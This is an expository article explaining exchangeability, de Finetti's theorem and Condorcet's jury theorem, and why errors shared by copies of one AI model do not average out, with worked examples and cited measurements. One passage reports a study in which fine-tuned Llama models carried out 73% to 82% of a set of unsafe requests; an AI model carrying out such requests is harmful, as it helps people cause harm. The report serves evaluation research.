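# Exchangeability and de Finetti's theorem: why copies of one AI model do not average out

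## Exchangeability and de Finetti's theorem

A set of uncertain outcomes is exchangeable if their joint probability stays the same whatever order they are listed in. Around 1930 the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that an infinite exchangeable sequence behaves exactly like repeated tosses of a single coin whose bias is unknown. Statisticians have mostly used his theorem in the foundations of Bayesian inference, which assigns probabilities to unknown quantities and revises them as data come in. The theorem also applies to a newer situation, a company running many copies of one AI model. A copy, or instance, is one running session of a model. Copies have the same weights, the numbers set in training, but may differ in random seed, prompt or memory.

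Safety arguments about copies of one AI model often assume that different copies make different mistakes, so the errors cancel when averaged over enough copies. By the law of large numbers, the average of many independent quantities with the same expected value approaches that value as more are included. For the errors to cancel in this way, they must be independent and have an expected value of zero.

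Suppose a worker zeroes a hundred scales separately, setting some a little high and some a little low. If you weigh a parcel on all of them, the average reading will be very close to the true weight. But if one badly set jig zeroed all hundred, the average will contain the jig's full error, and adding a thousand more scales zeroed by the same jig won't reduce that error.

### A coin of unknown bias

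Outcomes are independent when knowing one of them does not change the probability of another. For example, if a coin is known to be fair, the chance of heads is still one half after five heads in a row. Exchangeability is a weaker condition. Kirsch (2018), in *An elementary proof of de Finetti's Theorem*, calls a finite sequence exchangeable if its joint distribution is the same under every permutation, and an infinite sequence exchangeable if its first n outcomes are exchangeable for every n. For yes-or-no outcomes, this means that any two sequences of the same length with the same number of yeses are equally likely, regardless of order.

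Independent outcomes with a common probability are always exchangeable, but exchangeable outcomes need not be independent. *Exchangeable Random Sequences* (2012), a set of notes by the statistician Cosma Shalizi, gives a small example. Someone blindly picks one of two coins, one that lands heads 75% of the time and one that lands heads 25% of the time, and tosses it repeatedly. Before the first toss, the chance of heads is 50%. The order of the results doesn't affect their probability, so heads, heads, tails has the same probability as tails, heads, heads (0.094). But the tosses are not independent, because each one is evidence about which coin was picked. After h heads in n tosses, the odds in favour of the 75% coin are 3^(2h−n) to 1. After one head, the odds are 3 to 1 and the chance of heads on the next toss is 62.5%. After three heads in a row, the odds are 27 to 1 and the chance is about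 73%.

One toss does not affect the next, and a person who knew which coin it was would treat the tosses as independent. The dependence comes entirely from not knowing which coin it is. For the same reason, showing that two software sessions cannot communicate does not show that they are independent. They can run on different continents with no channel between them and still be as dependent, in the sense that matters for averaging, as two tosses of Shalizi's coin.

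### The theorem and its history

De Finetti's theorem turns the example into a general rule. Let X₁, X₂, X₃ and so on be yes-or-no outcomes, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, and suppose that the sequence is exchangeable and never ends. Then there is exactly one probability distribution μ on the numbers from 0 to 1 such that any particular record of n outcomes, s of them yeses, has probability

∫ θ^s (1−θ)^(n−s) dμ(θ).

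The outcomes behave as if someone first drew a number θ from μ and then independently tossed a coin of bias θ n times. They are conditionally independent, meaning independent for anyone who knows θ. For copies of a model, θ is their shared disposition, the unknown rate at which they all give a certain response in a certain kind of situation. Copies are natural candidates for the theorem because they run on the same weights and nobody has a reason, before looking at the outputs, to treat session 12 differently from session 700.

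The theorem does not require that anyone physically chose a θ. In a Pólya urn, each draw makes the same colour likelier on the next, and the draws obey the same formula even though no θ was chosen beforehand.

According to Cifarelli and Regazzini (1996), in *De Finetti's Contribution to Probability and Statistics*, de Finetti never took a course in probability; a biologist's paper on Mendelian heredity drew him to the subject around 1925, while he was a student in Milan. He laid the groundwork for exchangeability at the central statistical institute in Rome, where he worked until 1931, and then moved to Trieste to be an insurance actuary. His 1931 paper covered yes-or-no outcomes, and in 1937 he extended the result to sequences of real numbers, as Freer and Roy recount in *Computable de Finetti measures* (2009). He called the events "equivalent", but Maurice Fréchet's term, "exchangeable",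 became standard.

De Finetti used the theorem to defend his philosophical view that a probability is only a person's degree of belief. Critics could fairly ask what an "unknown probability" meant on that view. The theorem let him answer that a person who merely judges the order of some outcomes to be irrelevant must already reason as though there were an unknown long-run rate.

Hewitt and Savage (1955), in *Symmetric measures on Cartesian products*, extended the theorem from yes-or-no outcomes and real numbers to any compact Hausdorff space, a very broad class of topological spaces. Gavalakis, Johnson and Kontoyiannis (2024), in *Finite de Finetti bounds in relative entropy*, explain that the key idea was geometric. The exchangeable distributions form a convex set. Its corners are the distributions that make the variables independent and identically distributed, and every exchangeable distribution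 is a mixture of these. De Finetti credited Savage with the fact that colleagues no longer treated de Finetti's work as "a blasphemous but harmless heresy".

### Why it holds

The proof is short enough to outline, and it shows where θ comes from. This version is from McGill University's course notes, *The de Finetti Representation Theorem* (2023).

By exchangeability, all records of n outcomes with s yeses are equally likely, so we only need to find the probability of each total. If these n outcomes begin a much longer exchangeable record of length N, and we know that the longer record contains S yeses, then every arrangement of those S yeses is equally likely. The first n outcomes are therefore like n balls drawn without replacement from an urn with S balls marked 1 and N−S balls marked 0.

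As N grows, drawing without replacement becomes almost the same as drawing with replacement, because a few draws barely change the proportions in a huge urn. If 90% of the balls are marked 1 and the rest 0, the probability of drawing the sequence 1, 1, 0 is 0.100 with 10 balls in the urn, 0.0826 with 100 and 0.0812 with 1,000. The limit is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081, which is the probability of the same sequence in independent tosses of a coin with bias 0.9. In the limit, the proportion S/N of balls marked 1 becomes the bias of the coin.

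That proportion is uncertain because we don't actually know S. It has a probability distribution for every N, and these distributions have a limit, μ, as N goes to infinity (strictly, a compactness result called Helly's theorem guarantees a limit along some subsequence, which is enough). θ is the proportion of yeses in the infinite sequence, so it requires no assumption beyond exchangeability, and μ describes what one believes about θ before seeing any of the sequence.

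Kirsch instead uses the moments of μ, showing that the average value of θ^k under μ equals the probability that k outcomes are all yes. The probability that one copy answers yes (k = 1) and the probability that two copies both do (k = 2) together determine the variance of θ. An evaluator can therefore estimate that variance from pairs of copies without observing θ directly, but the pairs have to come from many separate draws of θ, for instance from many different questions. Running the same question ten thousand times gives a very good estimate of one θ but no information about how θ varies.

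### Where the average goes

Given θ, the copies are independent, so their average tends to θ by the law of large numbers. *Exchangeability, Conformal Prediction, and Rank Tests* (2020) includes this convergence, with probability one, in its statement of de Finetti's theorem. To anyone who does not know θ, the limit is random and cannot be predicted beforehand. Averaging more copies removes the scatter around θ but does not change θ.

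An invented example makes the difference plain. Let "yes" mean a correct answer, and suppose that on a certain kind of task a model is either competent, with θ = 0.9, or has a blind spot, with θ = 0.2. An evaluator gives the first possibility a probability of 0.8 and the second 0.2. The chance that a single copy is right is then

p = 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76.

A million copies will be right about 90% of the time or about 20% of the time, and the evaluator can safely rule out 76%. Someone who assumed the copies were independent would expect them to be right 76% of the time, give or take less than a tenth of a percentage point.

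To measure how far the copies fall short of independence, begin with the covariance of two outcomes, as do Kerns and Székely (2006), in *Definetti's Theorem for Abstract Finite Exchangeable Sequences*. Given θ, the two outcomes are independent and each has expected value θ, so the expected value of their product is the average of θ². Subtract the square of the average of θ, and what remains is Var(θ), the variance of the shared disposition. Dividing by the variance of a single outcome, p(1−p), produces the intraclass correlation ρ, the correlation between any two copies:

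ρ = Var(θ) / (p(1−p)).

In the example, Var(θ) is 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.7² = 0.0784 and p(1−p) is 0.1824, so ρ is about 0.43. If one copy is right, the chance that the next is right rises from 76% to 86%, and if the first is wrong, it falls to 43%. For yes-or-no outcomes, ρ always equals the difference between these two conditional probabilities, here 0.86 − 0.43.

The variance of the average follows by counting terms. A sum of n outcomes has n variances, each p(1−p), and n(n−1) covariances, each ρp(1−p). Adding them up and dividing by n² leaves

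Var(average) = p(1−p)[1+(n−1)ρ] / n.

With ρ = 0 this is the textbook p(1−p)/n, which shrinks to zero. With any positive ρ it shrinks only as far as ρp(1−p), which is Var(θ) again. One can also ask how many independent copies would have an average that varies just as much. Setting p(1−p)/n_eff equal to the expression above gives the effective number,

n_eff = n / (1+(n−1)ρ),

and however large n becomes, n_eff never exceeds 1/ρ. The ceiling in the example is about 2.3 copies.

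| Copies | Standard deviation of the average if independent | Standard deviation with ρ = 0.43 | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.427 | 0.427 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.302 | 0.361 | 1.40 |
| 10 | 0.135 | 0.298 | 2.05 |
| 100 | 0.043 | 0.282 | 2.30 |
| 1,000 | 0.014 | 0.280 | 2.32 |
| no limit | 0 | 0.280 | 2.33 |

The first ten copies provide most of the reduction in standard deviation that averaging can achieve here. Running a thousand copies instead of ten costs a hundred times as much and lowers the standard deviation from 0.298 to 0.280.

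The effective number matches only the variance. In the example, the distribution of the average of many copies has two peaks, one near 0.9 and one near 0.2, and looks nothing like the distribution for two or three independent copies. Finding the probability of a particular event requires going back to the integral. Ten independent copies with p = 0.76 would all be wrong about once in 1.6 million tries. Under the mixture, all ten are wrong about once in 47 tries, nearly always because the model has the blind spot.

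Both μ and ρ describe what someone knows about the model, rather than permanent properties of it, so both change with evidence. McGill University's notes show that Bayes's theorem updates μ using the outcomes already seen, and that later outcomes follow the same formula with the updated distribution in place of μ. One wrong answer lowers the probability that the model is competent from 80% to 33%, and three in a row lower it to below 1%. An evaluator who has settled on θ = 0.2 in this way can set ρ to zero and treat further copies as independent, but each copy will still be wrong four times out of five.

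A few copies thus give excellent evidence about θ, even though averaging over many copies cannot remove its effect. But someone has to mark the answers. Without an answer key, the evaluator sees only how often the copies agree, and a shared blind spot can also make them agree often.

### Shared and private error in estimates

The same thing happens with numbers, and there it is harder to spot. Suppose that copies of a model estimate how many days a repair will take, and that each estimate is a sum of three parts:

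estimate = truth + shared error + private error.

All copies have the same error in common, the shared error, perhaps because the training data led the model to underestimate some part of the job. Each copy also has a private error, drawn independently for each copy. Suppose both errors have an expected value of zero, with a standard deviation of 3 days for the shared error and 10 days for the private error. Averaging the estimates of n copies divides the variance of the private error by n but leaves the shared error unchanged, so the root-mean-square error of the average (its typical distance from the truth) is √(3² + 10²/n) days.

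One copy's estimate is typically off by about 10.4 days. Averaging ten copies reduces the error to 4.36 days and averaging a hundred reduces it to 3.16, which is a good reason to run a hundred. Averaging a million only reduces it to 3.00. The correlation ρ between two copies' estimates is 9/109, or about 0.08. Averaging any number of copies is therefore no more accurate than averaging about twelve (1/ρ) independent ones, even though most people would consider a correlation of 0.08 negligible.

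Worse, the usual check on precision misses the problem. An analyst would normally estimate the standard error of the average by dividing the standard deviation of the estimates by √n. But the shared error moves all the estimates together, so their spread reflects only the private errors. With a hundred copies, the analyst calculates a standard error of 1 day when the true figure is 3.16 days. If the errors are normally distributed, the analyst's 95% confidence interval contains the truth only about 46% of the time. Adding copies narrows the interval but leaves the shared error unchanged, so with a million copies the interval is about 0.04 days wide and contains the truth about once in 200 tries.

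People arguing about this misunderstand each other because "bias", "correlated error" and "noise" can all mean the gap between an answer and the truth. A known bias is an error whose size someone has measured. If the copies are known to overestimate repair times by 5 days, subtracting 5 days corrects the bias, and averaging does not change it. An uncertain shared error also pushes all the copies the same way, but nobody knows how far or in which direction. Its expected value can be zero, which makes the estimate unbiased in the textbook sense, but averaging a million copies still leaves all of it. Only information from outside the copies can reduce it, such as real repair times or a second source with different faults. Private noise differs from copy to copy, and it is the only part that averaging removes.

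An engineer who says that the copies' errors are independent given the weights and a colleague who says that they are correlated are both right. The engineer treats the shared error as a fixed but unknown number, which cannot create a correlation, so the copies' errors are independent and centred on that number. The colleague counts ignorance of the shared error as part of the uncertainty, which makes the copies' errors dependent and centred on zero. Both should expect the average to miss the truth by the shared error. It is a mistake to combine the engineer's independence with the colleague's expected value of zero and conclude that averaging removes the error, because the two properties come from different calculations.

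### Sets that come to an end

De Finetti's theorem requires an exchangeable sequence that could in principle continue forever. The smallest counterexample without that condition is an urn with two balls, one marked 0 and one marked 1, that are drawn one after the other. The results 0, 1 and 1, 0 each have probability one half, so the pair is exchangeable, and the results 0, 0 and 1, 1 never occur. If the pair were a mixture of coins, each with some probability θ of giving 1, the average of θ² would have to be zero, which forces θ to be 0, and the average of (1−θ)² would also have to be zero, which forces θ to be 1. Since θ can't be both, the pair is not a mixture of coins.

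The problem is that outcomes in a finite exchangeable set can be negatively correlated. This cannot happen in an infinite exchangeable sequence, where the covariance of two outcomes equals the variance of θ, which is never negative. For a finite set of N members, Kerns and Székely use the fact that the variance of a sum cannot be negative to show that the correlation ρ is at least −1/(N−1). A set with a correlation of −0.01 can therefore have only about a hundred members. Negative correlation makes the variance of an average lower than it would be under independence. For example, if a dispatcher gives a corrupted file to exactly one of ten copies, chosen at random, and only that copy fails, then each copy has a 10% chance of failing, ρ is −1/9, and the share of failures is always exactly 10%.

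Diaconis and Freedman (1980), in *Finite Exchangeable Sequences*, bounded the error in applying de Finetti's theorem to a finite set. They proved that the distribution of k outcomes from an exchangeable set of n lies within 2ck/n of a mixture of distributions with independent outcomes, where c is the number of values an outcome can take. For yes-or-no outcomes, the bound is 4k/n. The distance runs from 0 to 2, so the probability of any event differs by at most half of it. With ten copies from a fleet of a thousand, this means de Finetti's formula is off by at most two percentage points on any event. For outcomes with infinitely many possible values, such as numerical estimates, the bound is k(k−1)/n. Diaconis and Freedman also gave examples showing that neither rate can be improved.

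Their main tool was again to compare drawing from an urn with and without putting the balls back. Gavalakis and colleagues point out that the natural stand-in for μ is then the distribution of the proportion of yeses in the full set of n. As n goes to infinity, the error disappears and the proportion converges to a random limit. *Information-theoretic de Finetti-style theorems*, by Gavalakis and Kontoyiannis, recovers the original theorem from a finite one in this way.

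Kerns and Székely were less satisfied with such bounds. For their set of a hundred with a correlation of −0.01, a sharp bound for outcomes of any kind is of little use by the time k is a dozen, because it has reached about half of its maximum. They instead proved an exact formula for finite sets, in which some of the mixture's weights may be negative. For the two-ball urn, weights of −1/2 on θ = 0, −1/2 on θ = 1 and 2 on θ = 1/2 give the correct probabilities. But nobody can hold a belief with a probability of −1/2, so these weights can't represent uncertainty about a shared disposition.

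For copies of a model, the requirement of an endless sequence is usually mild. An operator can open another session on the same weights at any time, and the thousand-and-first session is no different in kind from the first thousand. Negative correlation has to come from some arrangement around the copies, such as a dispatcher or a quota, in which one copy's failure lowers another's chance of failing.

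## What copies of one AI model share

Without a dispatcher or a quota, copies of a model seem independent. A language model writes by calculating a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), using a random number to pick one, and repeating. The weights and the prompt fix the probabilities, and the seed fixes the random numbers. If two copies have the same weights, the same prompt and separate seeds, their answers are independent draws from one distribution, like two rolls of the same loaded die. Wang (2025) points out in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that people can't answer the same question twice independently, because nobody completely forgets a first attempt before making a second.

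As with Shalizi's coin, the correlation between copies comes from what an observer doesn't know. For the copies, that can be how hard a question is for the model or what training did to the weights.

### Seed, question and weights

A model's answer depends on the seed, the question, and the weights that training produced. Each copy has its own seed, so averaging removes the variation that seeds cause. Copies that answer the same question share its difficulty, and all copies share one set of weights. Those weights depend partly on chance, because training starts from random numbers and goes through the data in a random order. Repeating the same training recipe would produce different weights and perhaps different blind spots.

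The seeds are independent only if the software makes them so. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) ran small models on benchmarks 30 to 100 times each and checked whether groups of questions came out right or wrong together on the same passes. With a separate seed for every answer, none of twelve such runs showed more of this grouping than chance would produce. When all the questions in a pass had the same seed, they clearly did group together, because a random number that tipped one answer towards "B" tipped others the same way.

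Each pass can be thought of as one copy taking an exam. With separate seeds, no copy did noticeably better or worse overall than chance would explain. The test for this was fairly sensitive. On one model's 173 borderline questions, it would have detected a correlation of about 0.025 between questions, though it could have missed an effect confined to nine of them.

Wang similarly divides the variance of a model's benchmark results into variance in the model's success rate between questions and variance between repeated answers to the same question. For right-or-wrong answers, the share of the total variance that is between questions equals ρ for copies that all answer the same randomly chosen question.

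### How ρ depends on the observer

In an invented exam, half the questions are routine and half need a certain trick. On routine questions, each copy is right with probability 0.9, regardless of how training went. On trick questions, the probability is 0.8 if training taught the model the trick and 0.2 if it didn't. An observer who doesn't know whether it did considers the two possibilities equally likely.

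| What the observer knows | What the copies answer | Chance that one copy is right | ρ | Ceiling on the effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A trick question; training missed the trick | Same question | 0.20 | 0 | none |
| A trick question; training unknown | Same question | 0.50 | 0.36 | 2.8 |
| Training missed the trick; question unknown | Same question | 0.55 | 0.49 | 2.0 |
| Training instilled the trick; question unknown | Same question | 0.85 | 0.02 | 51 |
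| Neither | Same question | 0.70 | 0.40 | 2.5 |
| Neither | A separate random question each | 0.70 | 0.11 | 9.3 |

The sampling software is the same in every row. In the first row, the observer knows everything the copies share, so to that observer their answers are uncorrelated. In the last row, each copy gets its own question, so differences in difficulty average out and the copies share only the chance effects of training.

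The copies are exchangeable in all six rows, including the first, where ρ is zero. "Exchangeable" only means that the order carries no information, though people sometimes use it as if it meant "correlated".

### One model and 500 mathematics problems

*When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) measured the correlation within and between questions on one set of answers. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, produced the answers by attempting 500 competition mathematics problems. In each of five sessions it attempted every problem 256 times, and about 27% of its attempts were correct.

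If something about a session made the model better or worse at a problem, its success rate on that problem would vary between sessions by more than the chance variation in 256 attempts. It varied barely more than that. Bay and Yearick estimated the within-problem correlation at 0.0007 (95% confidence interval 0.0005 to 0.0009). When they pooled all 500 problems, the correlation between two attempts at the same problem was 0.401.

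Both numbers are right, because they apply to people who know different things. Someone who knows which problem the copies are facing, and wants to know how often the model solves it, can treat the attempts as practically independent, because 256 of them are as informative as about 217 independent ones. For someone who doesn't know which of the 500 problems the copies are facing, one correct attempt suggests that the problem is easy and raises the chance that the next attempt is correct from 27% to about 56%, while a wrong attempt lowers it to about 16%. For estimating the model's average score, 256 attempts at one problem are only as informative as about 2.5 independent ones.

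The two correlations fit together in a formula for clustered samples. If ρ_b is the correlation due to differences between problems and ρ_w is the correlation within a problem, then

ρ = ρ_b + (1−ρ_b)ρ_w.

The results of two attempts at the same problem are correlated because the attempts share its difficulty. The remaining variation can also be correlated if something else connects the attempts. With ρ_b = 0.402 and ρ_w = 0.0007, the formula gives a correlation of 0.402, close to the 0.401 that Bay and Yearick measured directly.

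The tiny within-problem correlation is mainly a check that the software drew its samples properly, because independent decoding makes ρ_w zero by construction, as Bay and Yearick say. The interval excludes zero, which is slightly odd, but a correlation of 0.0007 would still allow an effective number of about 1,400. The result comes from one small model at one temperature (the setting that controls how randomly the model chooses tokens), but the reason for expecting it applies to any model that samples with separate seeds.

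The measurement also resolves an ambiguity about θ. Bay and Yearick describe it in one place as a success rate drawn afresh for each session, which would make some sessions better than others, and in another as a rate that differs between problems. Their data rule out all but very small differences between sessions. *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?* (Liu, 2026) avoids the ambiguity by defining θ as a property of the item. Repeated calls on one item share the same success probability, and that probability differs between items.

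Bay and Yearick found similar between-problem correlations, from 0.41 to 0.61, in public logs of two larger Llama 3 models with 10,000 attempts per problem. An evaluator who wants a more precise benchmark score should therefore add problems, since extra attempts at the same ones soon stop helping.

But part of a pooled correlation comes from the questions rather than from shared weights, because some questions are hard for every model. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) compares the errors of four model families on 50 questions. Two runs of the same model had an error correlation of 0.68, which makes ten runs worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. Runs of different models had a correlation of 0.40, so, roughly speaking, sharing a model added the other 0.28.

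### Copies that give identical answers

Setting the temperature to zero removes the randomness of sampling, because the software then always takes the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding. Copies with the same prompt should then give identical answers, so θ is either 0 or 1 for each question. The variance of θ over questions reaches its maximum, p(1−p), so ρ is 1 and any number of copies is equivalent to one. The copies are still exchangeable, since swapping identical answers changes nothing.

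Real services don't quite achieve this. Computers round the results of additions, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that the order of addition on a busy server depends on how many requests the server processes together in a batch. If the two best scores are nearly equal, the rounding can change which token scores highest. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) cites work at Thinking Machines Lab that traces much of the visible inconsistency to this effect of batching. The calculation may be repeatable for a given batch, but the user doesn't control which batch a request is in.

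Software can make the result independent of the batch, but it is slow. In a test in *LLM-42* (2026), one request that needed a repeatable answer cut the throughput of the whole batch by 56%, which may be why operators largely keep such software for debugging and verification. So greedy copies sometimes disagree in deployment. Their disagreement adds very little useful diversity, because rounding only changes the output where the model was already close to a tie. If the model strongly favours a wrong answer, every copy will repeat it.

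### Weights as one draw from training

None of these measurements compared separate training runs of the same model, so they can't show how much chance in training affects the result. Training a large model dozens of times would cost too much, but Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) used a cheaper substitute in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*. In each of 80 runs on the same data, they reset the final layers of a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, to random values and continued its training.

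When 10% of the data came from the multiple-choice exam MMLU, the 80 models fell into two clusters. One scored near 0% because its models had not learned to answer in the required format. The other scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. The low-scoring cluster disappeared when more than 20% of the data came from the exam, or when the model was three times the size.

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, saw something similar without resetting any layers. They used Pythia, a family of small language models with ten training runs at each size. At the smaller sizes, some runs never learned to continue a repeated string of text, while at 160 and 410 million parameters all ten did. So a model can be either competent or blind, like the invented one in the previous section, at least when it is small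 and the skill is barely within its reach. For a bigger model, the skills barely within reach are presumably harder ones, but nobody has trained a frontier model 80 times to check whether its runs differ in the same way.

Chance can also affect how safe a model is after training. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models (trained them further on new data) five times, changing only the random seed. In the most extreme case, one seed produced a Llama model that carried out 73% of a set of unsafe requests, while another produced one that carried out 82%.

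Part of that gap is probably noise from sampling the answers. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) avoids this noise by using greedy decoding and changing only the training seed. The variation between training runs was still roughly twice the sampling error of a benchmark with 1,000 questions.

Copies of one deployed model can't show how θ varies between training runs. *Optimal transport based theory for latent structured models* (2026) explains that estimating how θ varies takes several exchangeable sequences. If the uncertainty is about training, each sequence has to come from a separate training run. A company with one trained model has one sequence, even if it has run ten million sessions. It can measure how θ differs between questions, but it has to rely on judgement or on experiments with smaller models to estimate how θ might have differed between training runs.

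### Is θ in the weights or in the observer?

Once training ends, the weights are fixed, and θ starts to look like a physical property. This reading is unusually literal for a language model. If a yes-or-no answer takes a single token, the program calculates θ on its way to answering, and anyone with the weights can read the value directly, which nobody can do with a coin's bias. For longer answers θ still exists, but it is a sum over more possible texts than anyone could list, so in practice people estimate it by sampling.

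De Finetti would have rejected this description. According to Berkovitz's *On de Finetti's instrumentalist philosophy of probability*, he thought no objective interpretation of probability made sense. In his view, θ is a way of organising an observer's uncertainty about what the copies will do.

The choice of reading affects what "correlated" means. In the previous section, the engineer who called the copies' errors independent took the physical reading, and the colleague who called them correlated took de Finetti's. In de Finetti's reading, two evaluators with different evidence can correctly assign different correlations to the same copies, so the correlation between copies of a model depends on which questions are asked and whose information is used.

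The two readings agree in the long run. *One Probability, Two Roles* (2026) shows that under exchangeability both the observed frequency and a correct forecaster's prediction for the next outcome converge to θ. But people usually make safety arguments before they have observed many outcomes, when they are worried that θ may be bad. A calculation that treats θ as known leaves out that risk. The physical reading still helps in deciding how to reduce the risk, because it directs attention to testing and inspecting one set of weights.

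### Does the theorem add anything?

Analyzing a laboratory experiment with a fixed prompt and properly separate seeds does not require de Finetti's theorem. Shared weights and separate seeds already make the copies conditionally independent, and the formulas for ρ and the effective number follow by ordinary algebra.

On a commercial service, conditional independence is harder to establish. Rounding makes an answer depend slightly on other customers' traffic. The provider may also route requests to different machines, reuse stored results or edit hidden instructions, and a customer can't inspect any of this. But the customer can apply de Finetti's theorem without knowing the mechanism. If the order of the sessions carries no information and the sequence could be extended indefinitely, then copies can depend on each other only through something they all share.

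Under exchangeability, neighbouring sessions can't resemble each other more than distant ones do, and failures can't come in blocks of ten, because either pattern would make some orderings more likely than others. The copies also can't systematically cancel each other's errors without a dispatcher, a quota or some similar arrangement.

The theorem is general, but it does not specify what θ consists of. Besides the weights, θ could include a faulty search index or today's hidden instructions, which someone who conditioned on the weights alone would overlook. The theorem also gives no value for ρ, which has to be estimated from data.

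The symmetry is a judgement that can be wrong. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz doubts that rational beliefs have to be symmetrical, and an operator who sees failures cluster on one afternoon has good reason to drop the assumption. An evaluator can restore the symmetry by drawing sessions from the logs at random, so that their order in the sample carries no information. Because the log is finite, de Finetti's theorem then holds only approximately, but by Diaconis and Freedman's bound the error is small as long as the sample is a small part of the log.

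### Different prompts, roles and versions

Exchangeability fails when an observer can tell copies apart in a way that is relevant to the outcome. For example, one copy may write code while another reviews it, only one may have a search tool, one may have a corrupted file in its memory, or half of them may run last month's version. In each case, swapping the outcomes of two copies can change the probability of the record.

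Even the examples in a prompt can sort copies into groups. In another of Ali's experiments, each pass over a benchmark began with its own set of five worked examples. One model copied the examples' answer letters. Another didn't, but its passes agreed more on borderline questions when they shared an example.

However, copies don't have to be identical to be exchangeable. A blog post, *understanding exchangeability in statistical modeling a thanksgiving themed post* (2022), criticises the statistician Kempthorne for assuming, in an argument about schools, that exchangeable units must be identical. Suppose an operator assigns ten prompt wordings to copies at random and doesn't record which copy gets which. The copies differ, but nobody can tell how, so their order still carries no information. If someone later learns which copy got which wording, and the wording affects their output, the copies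 are no longer exchangeable.

One can test whether the wording matters. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) measures how much a model's answers vary over ten seeds with the wording fixed, and separately how much they vary over 30 wordings at temperature zero. If the wording hardly changes the answers, the copies can stay in one group.

If it does move them, a weaker condition is available. Under partial exchangeability, copies are interchangeable within a group but not between groups. The idea is de Finetti's own, and Diaconis (2023), in *Approximate exchangeability and de Finetti priors in 2022*, begins a review with it. Each group g now has its own success rate θ_g. If every group could grow without limit, the probability of a particular record with s_g yeses among the n_g copies in each group is

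∫ ∏ θ_g^(s_g) (1−θ_g)^(n_g−s_g) dμ(θ₁, …, θ_G),

where the product runs over the G groups. The distribution μ now covers all the rates together, so it can express the belief that they rise and fall together. Copies sorted by both role and version fill the cells of a table, and *Partial Exchangeability for Contingency Tables* (2022) develops the idea for data of that kind.

How much an operator gains from different roles depends on the correlation r between their success rates. Suppose two roles have the same average success rate and the same ρ within each role, and an operator runs equally many copies in each. As the groups grow, the effective number of the overall average approaches

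2 / (ρ(1+r)).

The competent-or-blind model of the previous section had a ρ of 0.43, which gave a ceiling of 2.3 copies. If the two roles' rates always move together (r = 1), the ceiling stays at 2.3. It rises only to 2.6 at r = 0.8 and to 4.7 at r = 0. Both roles run on the same weights, so r is probably fairly high. The wording of the two prompts can't show how high, because prompts that look very different can leave the same blind spot in place. To estimate r, an evaluator needs marked answers from both roles on many different tasks.

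## Majority votes over repeated answers from one model

A simple way to use many copies of a model is to ask them all the same question and take the majority answer. If each answer is right more often than not, the argument goes, a large enough vote is almost certain to be right. The Marquis de Condorcet made this argument about human assemblies in 1785. According to Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012), Laplace gave the first formal proof in 1812, and the result was then forgotten until Duncan Black revived it in 1958. It is now called Condorcet's jury theorem and has become a standard defence of democracy.

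Condorcet's jury theorem concerns a choice between two alternatives, one of which is correct. Suppose that an odd number of voters choose independently, and that each is right with the same probability p, which is above one half. Then the chance that the majority is right rises with the number of voters and approaches certainty. Dietrich and Spiekermann give the example of 100,000 voters who are each right 51% of the time. The majority would be right with a probability of about 0.99999999987.

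Aksu (2026), in *Odds Law*, uses a standard inequality to show how quickly this happens. The chance that the majority of n voters is wrong is at most exp(−2n(p−½)²). For a model that is right on 60% of yes-or-no questions (p = 0.6), a vote of three would be right 64.8% of the time and a vote of 101 about 98% of the time, while a vote of 1,001 would be wrong at most about twice in a billion. If this held for copies, taking the majority answer from a thousand runs of a mediocre model would almost always give the right answer.

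### Where the argument fails for copies

The 60% in this calculation is an average over questions. In a vote, every copy answers the same question, and their shared success rate θ on that question may be far from 0.6. As more copies vote, the proportion of correct votes approaches θ. If θ is above one half, Condorcet's theorem applies with θ in place of p, and the majority becomes almost certain to be right. If θ is below one half, the same proof with "right" and "wrong" exchanged shows that the majority becomes almost certain to be wrong.

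The argument for voting makes the same mistake as treating the copies' repair estimates as both independent and centred on the truth. The 60% is correct for someone who doesn't know which question is coming, but the votes are correlated for that person. Given θ, the votes are independent, but θ may be below one half.

Dietrich and Spiekermann found this fault when the theorem is applied to people. They imagine a government that asks a group of economic advisers in late 2007 whether a recession is imminent, and keeps them from talking to each other. The advisers still read the same published evidence, and if it makes the banks look healthier than they are, most reasonable advisers will be wrong together. They may also rely on the same theory, or all have a headache from the same weather. Dietrich and Spiekermann therefore assume only that votes are independent given all such common causes.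 They then had to replace Condorcet's assumption about competence as well, because a voter who is right 60% of the time on average may do much worse when the shared evidence is misleading.

### How often an unlimited vote is wrong

In 1993 Krishna Ladha used de Finetti's theorem to study how much of Condorcet's result holds when votes are correlated. He assumed that the voters are exchangeable, as Braha and de Aguiar (2026) explain in *Majority Correctness in Social Networks*, so they share a random parameter. This parameter can represent a common source of information or a common way of processing evidence. Ladha showed that under broad conditions a majority is still more likely to be right than a single voter, though its advantage shrinks as the correlation grows.

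On a question with θ = 0.7, a majority vote of three raises the chance of a right answer from 0.7 to 0.784. With θ = 0.3, it lowers the chance from 0.3 to 0.216, an equal loss. Voting therefore helps overall if questions with θ above one half are common enough for their gains to exceed the losses on questions below it. Liu proves that adding votes never reduces accuracy if, at every distance from one half, questions above are at least as common as questions below.

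But accuracy usually has a ceiling below 100%. Aksu's theorem on shared causes gives it for copies that are independent given what they share. As the number of copies grows,

P(majority wrong) → P(θ < ½),

as long as θ has no chance of being exactly one half. The proof is one step from de Finetti's theorem, because the proportion of correct votes converges to θ. Bay and Yearick reached the same limit independently of Aksu's preprint, as a special case of a result about plurality votes.

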